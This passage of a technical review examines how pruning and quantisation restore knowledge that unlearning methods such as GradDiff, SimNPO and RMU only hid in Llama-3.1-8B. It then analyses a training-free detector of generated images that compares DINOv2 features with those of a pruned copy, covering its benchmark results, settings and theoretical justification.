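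Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, had already combined unlearning with pruning. They used Wanda and SparseGPT to remove 25% to 75% of the weights of Llama-3 8B, and concluded that compression generally hinders unlearning. They pruned both before and after unlearning, but only pruning afterwards tests whether the knowledge was hidden.

A 2026 course project tried plain magnitude pruning on a model that had already unlearned. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it had unlearned a tenth of the authors in TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, SimNPO, which is a variant of NPO, and RMU. The average probability given to the correct answers about the deleted authors was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for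 a retrained one.

| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

The authors are invented, so a pruned model can't have guessed these answers or known them from pretraining. The knowledge must have survived in the weights. Pruning 20% of the weights also raised GradDiff's score for general ability from 0.465 to 0.637, nearly the retrained model's 0.648. Someone checking only general ability would think pruning had improved the model.

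The project used one fairly small model and ran each setting once, so the exact figures and the ranking of the methods are uncertain. But the rises to above 0.9 are too large to be ordinary variation. The model had learned these facts in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, which makes the failure more worrying.

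### Why a small cut can undo unlearning

Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging everything else. Small changes can still have a large combined effect if they all shift an output in the same direction. Suppose unlearning shifts 1,000 weights by 0.002 each, always in the direction that lowers the score of a forbidden answer. With inputs of size 1, that score falls by 2. If 760 of these weights lie below the pruning threshold, removing them reverses 1.52 of that drop. Pruning also removes the weights' original values, but if those were about 0.001 in size with random signs, they would mostly cancel out, typically summing to only about 0.03. Pruning would therefore undo most of the unlearning while hardly changing the rest of the model.

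In the course project, the largest changes tended to fall on small weights. For GradDiff, 76% of the most changed weights in one type of layer were among the smallest tenth of that layer's weights. This is possibly because models are often trained in a 16-bit format whose steps are finest near zero, so a tiny update may register only on a small weight. But the concentration of changes in small weights can't fully explain why pruning reverses unlearning. RMU's changes were much less concentrated there, and pruning at 20% still reversed them almost completely. SimNPO resisted pruning best even though its changes were heavily concentrated in small weights. The size of the changes better matches how well each method resisted pruning, since SimNPO's were about twice as large as GradDiff's and more than three times as large as RMU's.

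Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of quantisation to rounding. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.32 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so a change from one to the other disappears. With 8 bits the steps are 16 times finer, so the two weights stay different. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise argues that a change smaller than half a step will often vanish.

This explanation is incomplete because some small changes carry a weight across a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of a tenth of a step moves one weight in ten by a whole step, so the average change is as large as before. Rounding fully erases an update only if the changed weights are away from the boundaries. Weights close to zero meet this condition because they all round to zero, so the concentration of changes in small weights would also help explain the quantisation results.

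In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause. They plotted the loss around the weights of an unlearned model and found that it changed much faster on the forget set than on the retain set. In their view, unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region where it suppresses the answers, and almost any small disturbance pushes it out. This could explain why pruning works even when the changes aren't concentrated in small weights. It doesn't explain so well why quantisation also improved knowledge of the retained articles, since a random disturbance would be more likely to damage that knowledge. Both causes may contribute.

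One small change can also hide many facts at once. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on new facts and measured how they lost old ones. Much of the early loss came from a single shift common to all the old facts, and removing one direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model restored many of them. Slower changes, different for each fact, caused losses that removing the shift couldn't repair. The researchers didn't study unlearning or pruning, but crude pruning could plausibly reverse a shared shift of this kind.

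Compression is a more informative test when the knowledge comes back than when it doesn't. Gradient ascent with no protection for other knowledge scored zero on the deleted articles before and after 4-bit quantisation, but only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the retained articles. A method can also pass the test by making changes too large to round away, whether or not the knowledge is gone. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes by using a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model. On the Harry Potter books, this kept one method's 4-bit score at 4.8 instead of 33.7, but the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Wang and colleagues instead simulated rounding during unlearning. For NPO with the prediction penalty, this lowered the 4-bit score on the deleted articles from 53.7 to 29.3, but the score on the retained articles also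 fell, from 48.8 to 31.6.

A pruned model may still hold hidden knowledge even if it scores below a retrained model. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score on the deleted news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 after 4-bit quantisation. This was still below the retrained model's 35.4, but the retrained model's score rose by only 2.8 points, so quantisation had probably brought back some hidden knowledge.

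## Detecting generated images by comparing a network with its pruned copy

Pruning can help detect generated images if it changes their features more than those of natural images. DINOv2 was trained mostly on natural images, but its loss is about equally low on generated ones, so the loss is a poor way to tell them apart. When Nie and colleagues removed the network's small weights, the features of generated images deteriorated sooner than those of natural images. They got the idea from Hooker and colleagues' finding that pruning does most harm to uncommon examples, and reasoned that generated images are uncommon in DINOv2's training data.

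### The procedure

The first two steps happen once, and the other three happen for every image.

1. Load DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the ViT-Large version with patches of 14 by 14 pixels.
2. Make a copy. In the fc2 matrix of the 16th of the copy's 24 blocks, set the 90% of weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Don't retrain.
3. Run the image through both networks and take the final feature from each.
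4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two features.
5. Call the image generated if the similarity is below 0.94287, and natural otherwise.

The cut removes about 3.8 million weights and leaves about 420,000 in the matrix. (One appendix calls the pruned block "block 15", apparently because it counts from zero.)

Real features have 1,024 numbers, but three are enough to show how the decision works:

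| | Original feature | Feature after pruning | Cosine similarity | Angle | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | 7/(3√6) = 0.953 | 17.7° | Natural |
| Image B | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 = 0.889 | 27.3° | Generated |

The threshold corresponds to an angle of about 19.5 degrees. Image A passes because pruning turned its feature by less than this, and the drop in the feature's length from 3 to about 2.4 doesn't affect the result. Image B fails because its feature turned by more than the threshold, even though its length stayed the same.

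### Results beside trained detectors

Nie and colleagues tested the detector on seven benchmarks and compared it mainly with detectors trained on labelled natural and generated images. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these, AIDE, which combines CLIP features with noise patterns from small parts of the image. FatFormer adapts CLIP to look for local traces of forgery. DRCT learns to tell photographs from copies reconstructed by a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. AEROBLADE needs no training and measures how closely the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion can reproduce an image.

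| Benchmark | Measure | Pruned copy | AIDE | FatFormer | DRCT | AEROBLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nine generators | AUROC | 92.20% | 93.71% | 93.68% | 90.36% | 57.87% |
| Sora and Open-Sora frames | AUROC | 90.45% | 90.62% | 89.36% | 82.16% | 60.19% |
| GenImage | Accuracy | 81.8% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 73.8% |
| DRCT-2M | Accuracy | 76.69% | – | 85.53% | 91.35% | – |
| Chameleon | Accuracy | 59.17% | 63.89% | 60.59% | 61.97% | 55.29% |

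On the ImageNet benchmark, the detector comes within about 1.5 points of the best detectors that require training. Its AUROC ranges from 85.74% for images from the diffusion model DiT to 96.47% for those from StyleGAN-XL. A linear classifier trained on features from the same DINOv2 network reached only 87.83%, so the quality of those features doesn't fully explain the result. Comparing the network with its pruned copy draws on information that the classifier didn't learn to use from its training images.

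The lead over other training-free methods is smaller than it appears in the table, because the only one included, AEROBLADE, does badly on this benchmark. *RIGID* (2024) adds noise to the image and compares DINOv2 features before and after. WePe, an earlier detector from the same group, adds noise to the network's weights instead. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) reports scores of 83.58% for RIGID and 87.99% for WePe on the same nine generators. The pruning detector is therefore about 4 points ahead of WePe, its closest training-free rival, compared with about 34 points ahead of AEROBLADE.

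The ImageNet test may also favour DINOv2 because the model's training set contained all of ImageNet-22k, a larger collection from the same source as the natural test images (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, *DINOv2*, 2023). The model's features for those images may be stable because it trained on them or on very similar ones, not because they are photographs. But the AUROC was almost as high, at 91.66%, on a benchmark of bedroom pictures from LSUN, which isn't among the curated datasets used to build the training set. So familiarity with ImageNet is unlikely to be the main reason the detector works.

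The test compared frames from videos generated by Sora and Open-Sora with natural images from LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web. The detector had an AUROC of 90.89% on Sora and 90.00% on Open-Sora, even though its settings came from a much older image generator. However, video frames differ from web images in compression, blur and typical subjects, whether the video is real or generated. Frames from real videos would have been a better comparison, because a detector that could only tell video frames from web images would then score no better than chance.

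### GenImage and DRCT-2M

*GenImage* (2023) introduced a benchmark with about 1.33 million natural images from ImageNet and 1.35 million images from eight generators. Each generator's subset has nearly equal numbers of natural and generated images, as *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) notes, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. The pruning detector's average accuracy is 81.8%, with a range of 77.7% to 87.3% across the generators.

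The trained detectors' higher averages owe a lot to three of the eight generators. In the usual GenImage test, detectors train on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Yan and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong have a similar design. FatFormer is at least 99.9% accurate on all three but only 55.8% accurate on BigGAN. These are the averages over the other five generators, calculated from the published accuracies:

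| Detector | Average over Midjourney, ADM, GLIDE, VQDM and BigGAN |
|---|---|
| DRCT | 86.3% |
| NPR | 83.2% |
| FatFormer | 82.2% |
| Pruned copy | 82.2% |
| SAFE | 79.8% |
| AIDE | 79.4% |

On generators unlike the one used for training, the pruning detector is about as accurate as most of the trained detectors, but DRCT is clearly more accurate.

GenImage also stores its natural images as JPEG files and its generated ones as PNG files, so a detector can score well by detecting compression. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, saved every image as a JPEG and retested a score modelled on RIGID, which, like the pruning score, compares DINOv2 features by cosine similarity. Its AUROC fell only from 69.2% to 68.2%. The pruning score probably benefits little from the file formats either, but it needs to be tested separately.

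DRCT-2M contains images from 16 generators, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion, and takes its natural images from COCO. Here the pruning detector beats only four of the ten trained detectors. It does relatively well on the three hardest sets, which contain diffusion reconstructions, scoring 68.6% to 70.7% while most trained detectors score close to 50%. But on ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images its accuracy is 71.8%, compared with over 90% for most trained detectors.

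Accuracy on the same generator also varies a great deal between benchmarks. For Stable Diffusion 1, it is 93.1% on DiffusionForensics, 80.8% on GenImage and 72.4% on DRCT-2M (the last two specify version 1.4). For LDM, an earlier model of the same type, the order is reversed, with 80.2% on DiffusionForensics and 93.9% on DRCT-2M. A single accuracy figure for a generator is therefore not very informative, because the prompts, the image processing and the natural images used for comparison can change the result as much as switching generators does.

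### Images that fooled people

Chameleon is much harder. Yan and colleagues collected generated images from AI art websites, where users often adjust settings many times to get a picture right. Two people judged each image independently, without knowing where it came from, and the benchmark includes only those that both took for real. The natural images came from the photography site Unsplash.

The pruning detector's 59.17% accuracy on Chameleon is barely better than the 57.1% from calling every image natural, since the dataset has 14,863 natural and 11,170 generated images. The difference is about 540 images out of 26,033.

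The trained detectors did little better, and many of them called almost everything natural. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a detector called Fusing, trained on all of GenImage, recognised 99.98% of the natural images and 0.02% of the generated ones. Nie and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for natural and generated images, so the pruning detector may have missed most of the generated images or wrongly flagged many photographs. These failures would need different remedies. For instance, if nearly all the scores were above the threshold, raising it might help.

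Moving the threshold has limits, though. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) adjusted the thresholds of nine other detectors and improved accuracy on Chameleon by up to 10%, but the detectors' scores for natural and generated images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate the two well.

The pruning detector was close to the best trained detectors of 2024 on some tests, but it isn't competitive with the best of late 2026. *SimLBR* (2026) reports beating earlier detectors on Chameleon by up to 25% in accuracy. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports an average balanced accuracy of 96.40% on eight standard benchmarks and 93.74% on three benchmarks of images found online. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on natural and generated images,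 so a detector that called every image natural would score 50%.

### Cost

The pruning detector needs no training and takes 2.5 seconds to check 100 images. DRCT takes 1.1 seconds but first needs 25.4 hours of training. At those speeds, DRCT would have to check about 6.5 million images before its total time, including training, fell below the pruning detector's. AEROBLADE also needs no training but takes 17.6 seconds per 100 images.

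The pruning detector could probably be faster still. The original and the copy do the same calculation until fc2 in the 16th block, so a program could do that part once and then continue with both versions. It would run 24 blocks for the original and little more than the last eight for the copy, instead of 48 in all, saving nearly a third of the computation.

### Choosing the settings

The method requires choosing which block and matrix to prune, how heavily to prune, and where in the network to compare the features. Nie and colleagues varied each of these choices on the ImageNet benchmark.

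The choice of block to prune matters little, except that pruning the top block, nearest the output, gave much worse results. The proposed explanation is that this directly damages the high-level features of natural images.

The choice of matrix matters somewhat more. The results for this test are given as average precision, another measure of ranking, on which guessing scores about 50% when the two kinds of image are equally common. Pruning fc2 gave 91.45%, compared with 88.77% for the value matrix, 87.07% for fc1, 86.02% for the key matrix and 85.06% for the query matrix. Pruning all of them together gave 87.13%, worse than pruning fc2 alone, so pruning more matrices doesn't necessarily improve detection.

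The query, key and value matrices have about a million weights each, a quarter as many as fc1 or fc2, so pruning them to the same sparsity removes only a quarter as many weights. Pruning the value matrix still gave better results than pruning fc1. One possible reason is that pruning the value matrix or fc2 changes the content of the features more directly than pruning the other matrices does.

Sparsity can vary widely with little effect on the detector. Performance drops only when too little of the network is pruned, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the two networks' features being practically identical. But even tiny differences would give a high AUROC if they were consistently larger for generated images. The drop suggests that light pruning doesn't produce this pattern consistently, or that rounding errors hide it when every similarity is close to 1.

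The results for different layers give the best idea of how the signal develops. In this test, the cut stays in the 16th block, but the similarity comes from the output of a later block instead of the final feature. Counting blocks from one, the AUROC is:

| Features compared after block | Average of nine generators | ADM | DiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 79.92% | 70.32% | 85.69% |
| 18 | 71.48% | 63.93% | 80.19% |
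| 19 | 85.66% | 78.64% | 88.34% |
| 20 | 90.33% | 86.90% | 89.80% |
| 21 | 90.92% | 86.42% | 89.72% |
| 22 | 91.33% | 87.15% | 89.99% |
| 23 | 92.14% | 91.04% | 86.37% |
| 24 | 92.20% | 91.97% | 85.74% |

One block after the cut, the shift distinguishes generated images from real ones fairly poorly. Detection improves mostly over the next three blocks, which apparently react to the shift more strongly when the image is generated. Another possible reason that pruning the top block gives poor results is that no later blocks remain to enlarge the difference. The drop at block 18 has no obvious explanation.

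Comparing features from the last layer works best on average, but not for every generator. Over the last two blocks, the AUROC rises by almost five points for ADM but falls by more than four for DiT, so a detector meant mainly for DiT images would do better to compare features after block 22.

### Removing a whole block

Nie and colleagues also tried a structured version, in which they remove one entire block from the copy. A block of this network has about 12.6 million weights, more than three times as many as the main method removes but still only 4% of the total.

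Removing an early block usually works, and removing a top block works badly, as with unstructured pruning. But if the second block is removed, the similarity score can't separate natural images from generated ones at all. This is probably because the network needs that block to extract usable features from any image, so removing it changes the features of natural images as drastically as those of generated ones.

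This makes the structured version riskier to use on an unfamiliar network. Because blocks near the second one work well, a user couldn't tell from its position that it should be avoided, and would have to test it on images to discover the problem.

### What "data-free" leaves out

The pruning step uses no images, but Nie and colleagues chose the settings using 1,000 natural images from ImageNet and images from ProGAN, an early generator. They set the threshold to the value that correctly classified the most images in a set of 1,000 ProGAN images and 1,000 natural ones. The detector therefore depends on labelled examples of both kinds.

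That is still far less than a trained detector uses. Trying every combination of 24 blocks, five matrices and ten sparsities would mean comparing 1,200 detectors, whereas training adjusts thousands or millions of weights. With so few options, the settings are less likely to fit peculiarities of ProGAN, and the results on newer generators suggest that they mostly don't. But the natural images used to choose the settings came from ImageNet, which also supplied those in two of the main benchmarks. A user with different kinds of photographs, such as medical scans, would have to check the settings again.

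These examples affect the AUROC results on ImageNet and Sora only through the settings, but they affect the accuracy figures through both the settings and the threshold.

The pruning detector also had an advantage in the accuracy comparisons because its threshold was chosen to maximise accuracy on a validation set, while trained classifiers normally use a fixed cut-off of 0.5. On DiffusionForensics, UnivFD, a linear classifier on CLIP features, had an average precision of 91.7%, not far below the pruning detector's 94.6%, but its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 88.5%. Much of the accuracy gap probably comes from UnivFD's cut-off, not from a poorer ranking of the images.

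### Does the threshold carry over?

To see how much the threshold depends on the validation images, Nie and colleagues chose it again with images from each of GenImage's eight generators in turn, and measured accuracy on GenImage each time. Seven of the thresholds were between 0.935 and 0.947 and gave accuracies of 81.3% to 82.0%. The eighth, chosen with images from VQDM, was 0.912 and gave 79.4%.

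The paper describes this variation as substantial, but it is much smaller than the differences between benchmarks. The threshold chosen with BigGAN images, 0.94287, is identical to the one supposedly chosen with ProGAN images and gives the same 81.8% accuracy, so one of the labels may be wrong. If the main threshold really came from BigGAN images, it was chosen using one of the generators in the test, but the similar results from other thresholds suggest that this made little difference.

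The test also varied only the generated images, so it doesn't show how well the detector works when the natural images change, as they do on DRCT-2M and Chameleon. If photographs from a new source generally have lower similarities, the detector will flag too many of them, however well it recognises generated images.

A threshold can fail even more badly if generated images score higher than natural ones. With their RIGID-style score, Zhou and Wang found that at one noise level the average similarity was 0.947 for natural images but 0.957 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving an AUROC of 41%, worse than guessing. Less noise restored the expected order, and much more noise lowered the AUROC to 15%. They recommend reporting results for each generator separately and checking the order of the scores on each family of generators before setting a threshold. The pruning detector's accuracy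 is above 50% for every generator in the GenImage, DRCT-2M and DiffusionForensics results, so its scores don't seem to be reversed at the chosen settings, though they might be at other sparsities.

Even if the threshold carried over perfectly, the detector would produce many false alarms where generated images are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are generated, the rest are photographs, and the detector correctly classifies 82% of each kind. It would flag 82 generated images and 1,782 photographs, so fewer than one in twenty flagged images would be generated. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more generated images.

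## Why generated images shift more, and where the detector fails

Pruning harms a network most on uncommon examples. Nie and colleagues count generated images as uncommon because such images were either scarce in the training data of DINOv2 and CLIP or unlike the rest of it. On this view, weights that contribute little to the features of photographs may still support the more fragile features of generated images.

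"Scarce" and "unlike the rest" are different properties, though. DINOv2 may have seen very few generated pictures of dogs, but if they look just like photographs of dogs, it should handle them equally well. The evidence suggests that distance from natural images matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection*, which introduced WePe, compares bedroom photographs with pictures from seven generators, using FID computed from DINOv2 features. Here are those distances beside the AUROC of WePe and of the pruning detector on the same generators:

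| Generator | FID from photographs | WePe | Pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 18.3 | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| StyleGAN | 52.3 | 83.5% | 90.9% |
| iDDPM | 59.9 | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| DDPM | 80.4 | 88.8% | 92.8% |
| Diffusion GAN | 116.1 | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Unleashing Transformer | 130.0 | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| Projected GAN | 132.8 | 95.3% | 98.4% |

WePe's AUROC rises consistently with FID, and so does the pruning detector's, except for two pairs of neighbouring generators that are out of order. This is a bad sign for both detectors, because better generators have lower FID, meaning their images are closer to photographs. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, observed that the distance between generated and natural images in DINOv2's feature space was already shrinking as generators improved.

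An image can also be unusual without being generated. In WePe's tests, the features of cartoons not made by a generative model shifted about as much as those of generated images, so WePe would wrongly flag them. The pruning detector probably makes the same mistake with drawings, scans and other pictures unlike ordinary photographs.

### What Proposition 3.4 proves

Nie and colleagues turn their explanation into mathematics with the Jacobian $J(x)$ and the removed weights $\Delta\theta$. For a set of images $D$, they define the average sensitivity to the cut as

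$$S_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\|J(x)\,\Delta\theta\|^2\big]$$

and assume that it is larger for generated images than for natural ones, by a margin set by some positive number $\omega$:

$$S_{\text{gen}} - S_{\text{nat}} \ge \omega\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Let $M_{\text{gen}}$ and $M_{\text{nat}}$ be the actual mean squared shifts of the features. Proposition 3.4 states that, if the features depend smoothly enough on the weights, there is a constant $C$ such that

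$$M_{\text{gen}} - M_{\text{nat}} \ge \omega\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2 - C\,\|\Delta\theta\|^3$$

The proof bounds the error of the first-order approximation. Each image's shift equals $-J(x)\Delta\theta$ plus an error whose length is at most a constant times $\|\Delta\theta\|^2$. The squared length of the shift is therefore $\|J(x)\Delta\theta\|^2$ plus terms that, for a small cut, total at most a constant times $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$. The result follows from comparing the lowest average squared shift these bounds allow for generated images with the highest they allow for natural images.

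Suppose $\omega$ is 1 and $C$ is 2. If $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008, so generated images must shift more on average. If $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is 0.75, the bound is 0.56 − 0.84 = −0.28, which allows a gap in either direction. Nie and colleagues measured neither $\omega$ nor $C$, so it is unclear which case applies to their detector.

The cut may not be small, since it probably changes the fc2 matrix by about three-quarters of its length. Much of the detector's signal also develops in later blocks, where the first-order approximation is no longer exact.

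The larger weakness is that the assumption nearly contains the conclusion. To first order, $S_D$ simply is the mean squared shift. The proposition therefore says that generated images shift more if they shift more to first order and the remaining effects are small enough. Nothing in it refers to how many generated images the network trained on, so it doesn't derive the gap from rarity. (An appendix makes a parallel argument about the loss. It assumes a gap in curvature instead, and again nobody measured the gap.)

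Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee a good detector, because it is only about averages. Suppose every natural image has a squared shift of 2, nine generated images have a squared shift of 1, and a tenth has 20. The generated images average 2.9, yet the detector would rank nine of the ten as more natural than any natural image. The proposition is also about the length of the shift, while the detector measures the angle, and a long feature vector can shift far while barely changing direction.

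A fairly easy way to test the assumption would be to shrink the small weights by 1% instead of deleting them, record how far each feature moves, and multiply by 100. This estimates $J(x)\Delta\theta$ directly. Comparing it with the shift from deleting the weights would show how much the proposition leaves out.

### Forgetting or general sensitivity

A simpler explanation is that the network's features are less stable for generated images, whatever disturbs them. Pruning would then be one disturbance among many, and it wouldn't matter whether the network had forgotten anything. Nie and colleagues' comparison of pruning rules gives this explanation a good deal of support:

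| Change to the weights | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Zero the smallest | 92.20% |
| Zero a random selection | 86.29% |
| Replace the smallest with random noise | 86.03% |
| Zero the largest | 83.69% |

All four pruning rules work. Zeroing weights at random keeps 86% of the main method's advantage over guessing. If small weights have a special role in representing rare images, that role accounts for at most about six points of AUROC.

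Even those six points may have another cause, because the four changes differ in size. If each affected 90% of the weights, and the weights follow a bell curve, zeroing the smallest removes about 56% of the matrix's sum of squares, zeroing a random selection removes about 90%, and zeroing the largest removes more than 99.9%. The bigger cuts may disturb photographs too much, so removing a random 56% of the weights would be a fairer comparison. Nie and colleagues also presumably chose the block, matrix and sparsity to suit the main method, which would give it a further advantage.

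The result for the largest weights is striking for the same reason. That cut would leave almost nothing of the fc2 matrix in the 16th block, so the layer would contribute practically nothing, yet the detector would still reach 84%. Most of the signal doesn't seem to depend on carefully choosing which weights to remove.

### Adding noise to the weights

WePe adds random noise to the weights in the first 19 of DINOv2's 24 blocks, without removing any. It scales the noise to the size of each block's weights and compares the features before and after. The researchers interpret the result as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more training data would reduce. Many slightly different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. Networks with those weights should agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones, and adding noise is a crude way to sample such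 networks.

They define the uncertainty $u(x)$ as the variance of a prediction across $n$ noisy copies with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$. Computing it requires a second network from DINOv2's training, which they didn't have, so they use an upper bound instead. With every feature $f$ scaled to length 1, and assuming that the noisy features average out to the original one,

$$u(x) \le 2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x;\theta_k)\cdot f(x;\theta)$$

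With one noisy copy, the right-hand side is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.1. Ranking images by this bound is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity, so WePe and the pruning detector use the same score and differ only in how they change the weights.

The kind of noise hardly affects WePe's AUROC on the nine ImageNet generators, which is 87.99% with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, 89.06% with uniform noise and 87.13% with Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. The pruning detector scores higher, but the two methods aren't directly comparable because WePe disturbs 19 blocks, while the pruning detector disturbs one matrix.

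The WePe paper also includes a theorem that features of natural images are, on average, no more sensitive to weight changes than features of generated images. The proof is weak. It relies on the claim that training on natural images drives their sensitivity to about zero. Since sensitivity can't be negative, generated images would then have to be at least as sensitive. But a network can have a stable loss without having stable features. In the paper's own tests, noise in the 23rd block alone reduced the average similarity for natural images to 0.35, so their sensitivity was far from zero.

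### Disturbing the image instead

If generated images are generally less stable, disturbing the image should reveal it as well as disturbing the network. *RIGID* does this with slight random noise. Choi, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness*, propose a more elaborate method called WaRPAD:

1. Enlarge the image and cut it into squares of 224 by 224 pixels, either 16 or 36 of them.
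2. In each square, use a wavelet transform to isolate the fine detail, meaning the differences between neighbouring pixels, and subtract a tenth of it.
3. Compare DINOv2's features for each square before and after, using cosine similarity.
4. Average the similarities, and treat a low average as a sign of a generated image.

Choi and colleagues base this on how DINOv2 was trained. Training took different crops of the same picture, resized them to a standard size, and adjusted the network to give them similar features. Cropping and resizing change fine detail, so the network learned to ignore such changes, but it learned this on real images. On GenImage, WaRPAD's AUROC was 94.6%, compared with 82.0% for RIGID. On Synthbuster, a benchmark that includes commercial generators, WaRPAD scored 83.4% and RIGID 58.7%. On Synthbuster's DALL-E 3 images, however, WaRPAD scored 42.2%, below the 50% expected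 from guessing.

WaRPAD's results with other networks weaken the rarity explanation. On Synthbuster, it scored between 70.7% and 83.4% with four networks that had learned to give different crops of an image similar features, but 48.6% with BEiT and 62.0% with ViTMAE, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Generated images were presumably no more common in those two networks' training data than in the other four's. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make a network's features for generated images less stable, at least when the disturbance is in the image. Their stability also depends on what the network learned to ignore.

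The results are also evidence against the broadest version of the sensitivity explanation, that generated images are less stable under every disturbance. When Choi and colleagues replaced WaRPAD's Haar wavelet with db2, another standard wavelet, the AUROC on Synthbuster fell from 83.4% to 51.2%. According to their analysis, DINOv2's features for real images were no longer stable after this change.

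The layer that best separates real from generated images also depends on the disturbance. *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) blurred images slightly and compared CLIP's features at every layer. The gap between real and generated images was largest in the middle of the network. Comparing features at layer 13 gave an AUROC of 93.0% on GenImage, against 81.3% for RIGID. The pruning detector does best on average with the final layer, perhaps because its disturbance enters only at the 16th block and the later blocks must enlarge it, whereas blur affects the calculation from the start.

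General sensitivity explains the pruning results better than forgetting does, provided it means sensitivity to moderate disturbances that leave photographs stable. Forgetting may still make a smaller contribution.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in a layer's weights produces an expected squared shift, to first order, of $\sigma^2\|J(x)\|_F^2$, where $\|J(x)\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in $J(x)$. Noise therefore measures sensitivity in every direction at once, and pruning measures it in one direction. For a matrix with $d$ weights, the two can be compared with the ratio

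$$R(x) = \frac{\|J(x)\,\Delta\theta\|^2}{\|J(x)\|_F^2\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2/d}$$

A ratio of 1 means that pruning shifts the feature as much as random noise of the same total size would. If generated images are just more sensitive in general, $R$ should be about the same for them as for photographs. If the small weights matter especially for generated images, $R$ should be higher for them.

An even simpler experiment would double the small weights instead of deleting them. This changes the matrix by the same amount in the opposite direction, so to first order each feature shifts as far as it does under deletion. Proposition 3.4 also applies to doubling, although doubling removes nothing. If doubling worked equally well for detecting generated images, there would be no reason to describe the effect as forgetting.

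Neither experiment would show whether rarity in the training data causes the difference. To test this, researchers would have to train several copies of one network from scratch, varying the share of training images that come from a single generator. If rarity is the cause, images from that generator should become more stable under pruning as their share rises. Unusual photographs and images from other generators would serve as controls.

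A feature can shift and still carry the same information, so the larger shift on generated images may not mean that the pruned copy handles them worse in practice. To test this, someone could train one classifier to recognise objects from the original features and another from the pruned copy's features, then check whether accuracy drops more between the two on generated images than on photographs.

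### Dependence on the backbone

The pruning detector's performance varies greatly with the backbone, and WePe's varies in the same way. These are the AUROCs on the ImageNet benchmark, with the DINOv2 networks in order of size:

| Backbone | Pruned copy | WePe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 74.01% | 72.83% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 85.74% | 81.82% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92.20% | 87.99% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 88.12% | 84.92% |
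| CLIP ViT-L | 85.92% | 84.82% |

Both detectors rank the five backbones in the same order, which suggests that they rely on largely the same property of the network. That property seems unlikely to be rarity. The four DINOv2 networks share the same collection of training images, yet the pruning detector's AUROC differs by 18 points between them. It also does poorly on three older networks, MoCo, SwAV and DINO, with AUROCs between 72.7% and 77.9%. These networks date from 2020 and 2021, so generated images were probably at least as rare in their training data as in DINOv2's. A network apparently has to represent photographs very well before its features are stable enough for the comparison to work.

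The drop at ViT-g, the largest network, may come from the pruning settings. ViT-g has 40 blocks, and the best place to prune a 24-block network may not be the best place to prune ViT-g. Nie and colleagues instead attribute the drop to ViT-g's size, since pruning a single layer barely affects its final features. But WePe disturbs many blocks, and its AUROC drops too. A larger network also doesn't always make a worse detector. WaRPAD did at least about as well with ViT-g as with ViT-L on all three of its benchmarks.

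Nie and colleagues suggest that learning from captions made CLIP's features capture mainly what an image shows, and less of the subtler differences between photographs and generated images. WePe's AUROC of only 68.25% with BLIP, another network trained on images and text, fits this explanation.

A network that is better at ordinary tasks won't necessarily make a better detector, so anyone who wants to use a different backbone needs labelled images to test it on.

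### An audit of two related detectors

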